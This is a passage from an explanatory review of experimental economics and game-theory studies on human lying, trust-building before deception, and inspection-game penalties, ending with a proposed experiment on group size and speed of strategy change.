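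A dislike of lying explains only part of this result. If all senders dislike lying as much as losing 16 points, they find lying and telling the truth equally attractive when about 63 percent of receivers trust, which matches the observed rate. But receivers still do equally well by trusting or distrusting only when half of all messages are false, so the predicted share of liars remains 50 percent. As in the inspection game, a penalty on one side changes the other side's behavior. Only 37.5 percent of senders lied, so receivers would have done best to trust every message.

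The participants also estimated how many receivers would trust the message. Judging by these estimates, 29.2 percent of senders tried to deceive by lying, and 26.6 percent by telling the truth while expecting the receiver to distrust them. Almost half of all attempted deception used true messages, which supports Sutter's earlier finding. Another 35.7 percent of senders told the truth although they expected most receivers to believe it.

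In a second version, receivers could cancel both players' payoffs after learning the outcome. Lying fell to 25 percent, even though a receiver who only wants points would never cancel. Participants always played this version second, which may explain some of the decline.

In the first study in *Face-to-Face Lying* (Elaad and Gonen-Gal, 2022), 156 people played in pairs for ten rounds in each role. The sender hid a white or black ball in one hand and tried to convince the receiver that it was white. Men lied more often than women, and did so again in a second study of 100 people with payoffs that encouraged lying and disbelief. Differences in how well men and women detected lies were inconsistent. Ten rounds gave players some chance to learn, but each faced only one opponent and had no group of senders or receivers to copy.

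### Telling the truth until it matters

People can also tell the truth at first so that a later lie is believed. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) tested this with 417 people. In the main version, a receiver faced the same sender for 20 periods. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's guesses were from the truth. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

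About 28 percent of human senders told the truth for four periods and then lied in the fifth, twice the 14 percent that standard theory predicts. These senders also scored higher, averaging 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

Receivers knew that human senders lied half the time overall. After four true messages, the sender was less likely to be a computer than a person about to lie. But a receiver who assumed that people were equally likely to lie in every period would think the chance that the sender was a computer had risen from 20 to 80 percent, and would expect a lie in the fifth period with a probability of only 10 percent.

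Of the receivers who had seen four true messages, 57 percent never became more cautious, even in the fifth period, while 24 percent became more trusting over the first four periods and more cautious in the fifth. Some seem to have learned from being deceived. In the last two of five games, 30 percent of those who had fallen for the tactic before showed this caution, compared with 3 percent of those who had not. When receivers also knew the senders' payoffs, the tactic benefited senders in the first two games but brought no clear advantage in the last three.

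This is some of the clearest evidence that successful deception produces distrust. Five games are too few to tell whether senders would then abandon the tactic and receivers become trusting again, so it doesn't show a full cycle. The result also depends on the setting, since only 5 percent of senders used the tactic when the game ended after the fifth period. Neither standard theory nor Ettinger and Jehiel's own explanation predicts this.

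*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) tested a computational model of the same process with an online experiment. In the model, attempts to deceive easily undermine trust, but a sender can build trust by being consistently honest and exploit it later. So a population of senders who are honest most of the time may include many who are waiting for a good moment to lie. The coin-toss game leaves out this behavior because its strategies are fixed.

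### Do heavier penalties reduce cheating or checking?

In the inspection game, a heavier penalty should reduce inspections and leave the crime rate unchanged. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut, whose notation Ishikawa and Fontanari use, tested this in laboratory experiments published in 2009. Heavier penalties reduced inspections, as predicted, but they also reduced crime.

Rauhut attributed the effect on crime to limits in people's strategic reasoning. The political scientist George Tsebelis had called one such mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. People who make it treat the risk of an inspection as a fixed probability when it depends on another person's decisions. They will commit fewer crimes when the penalty rises, without considering that inspectors may check less often.

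Simple copying could have a similar effect in a short experiment. Suppose that in Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations the gain and reward are both 4, the inspection cost is 1, and the strategies start evenly mixed. The share of criminals at first falls by about 0.04 per unit of time with a penalty of 10 and by 0.12 with a penalty of 100. Experimenters who stopped early would see less crime under the heavier penalty, even though the average over a full cycle is the same. To tell whether the penalty deterred crime or the fall was only the start of a cycle, they would have to let the groups play long enough that crime could rise again.

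### Group size and speed of change

No experiment on deception appears to have varied group size or given one role more chances to change strategy than the other. The main results for finite populations, including the advantage of the slower role, therefore remain untested. The experiment with three strains of *E. coli* ran until only one strain was left, but those bacteria don't have separate sender and receiver roles.

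People are hard to test this way because they reason as well as copy. A sender who notices that nobody believes the reports can think of telling the truth without seeing anyone else do it. This brings back a lost strategy, much as mutation does, so a group of people who all come to use the same strategy may not keep using it.

A small experiment could still test the effect of speed. Experimenters could form groups of three senders and three receivers, start equal numbers of groups in each of the four mixed states, and show each player only the result of one other player in the same role. The slower role would get half as many opportunities to switch strategies as the faster one. If people copied as Vieira and Fontanari assume, receivers would win in about 71 percent of groups when they were slower and 29 percent when they were faster. About 25 groups of each kind, or 300 people in all, would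 usually be enough to detect this difference. If people worked out the better strategy for themselves, the slower role's advantage should shrink or reverse.
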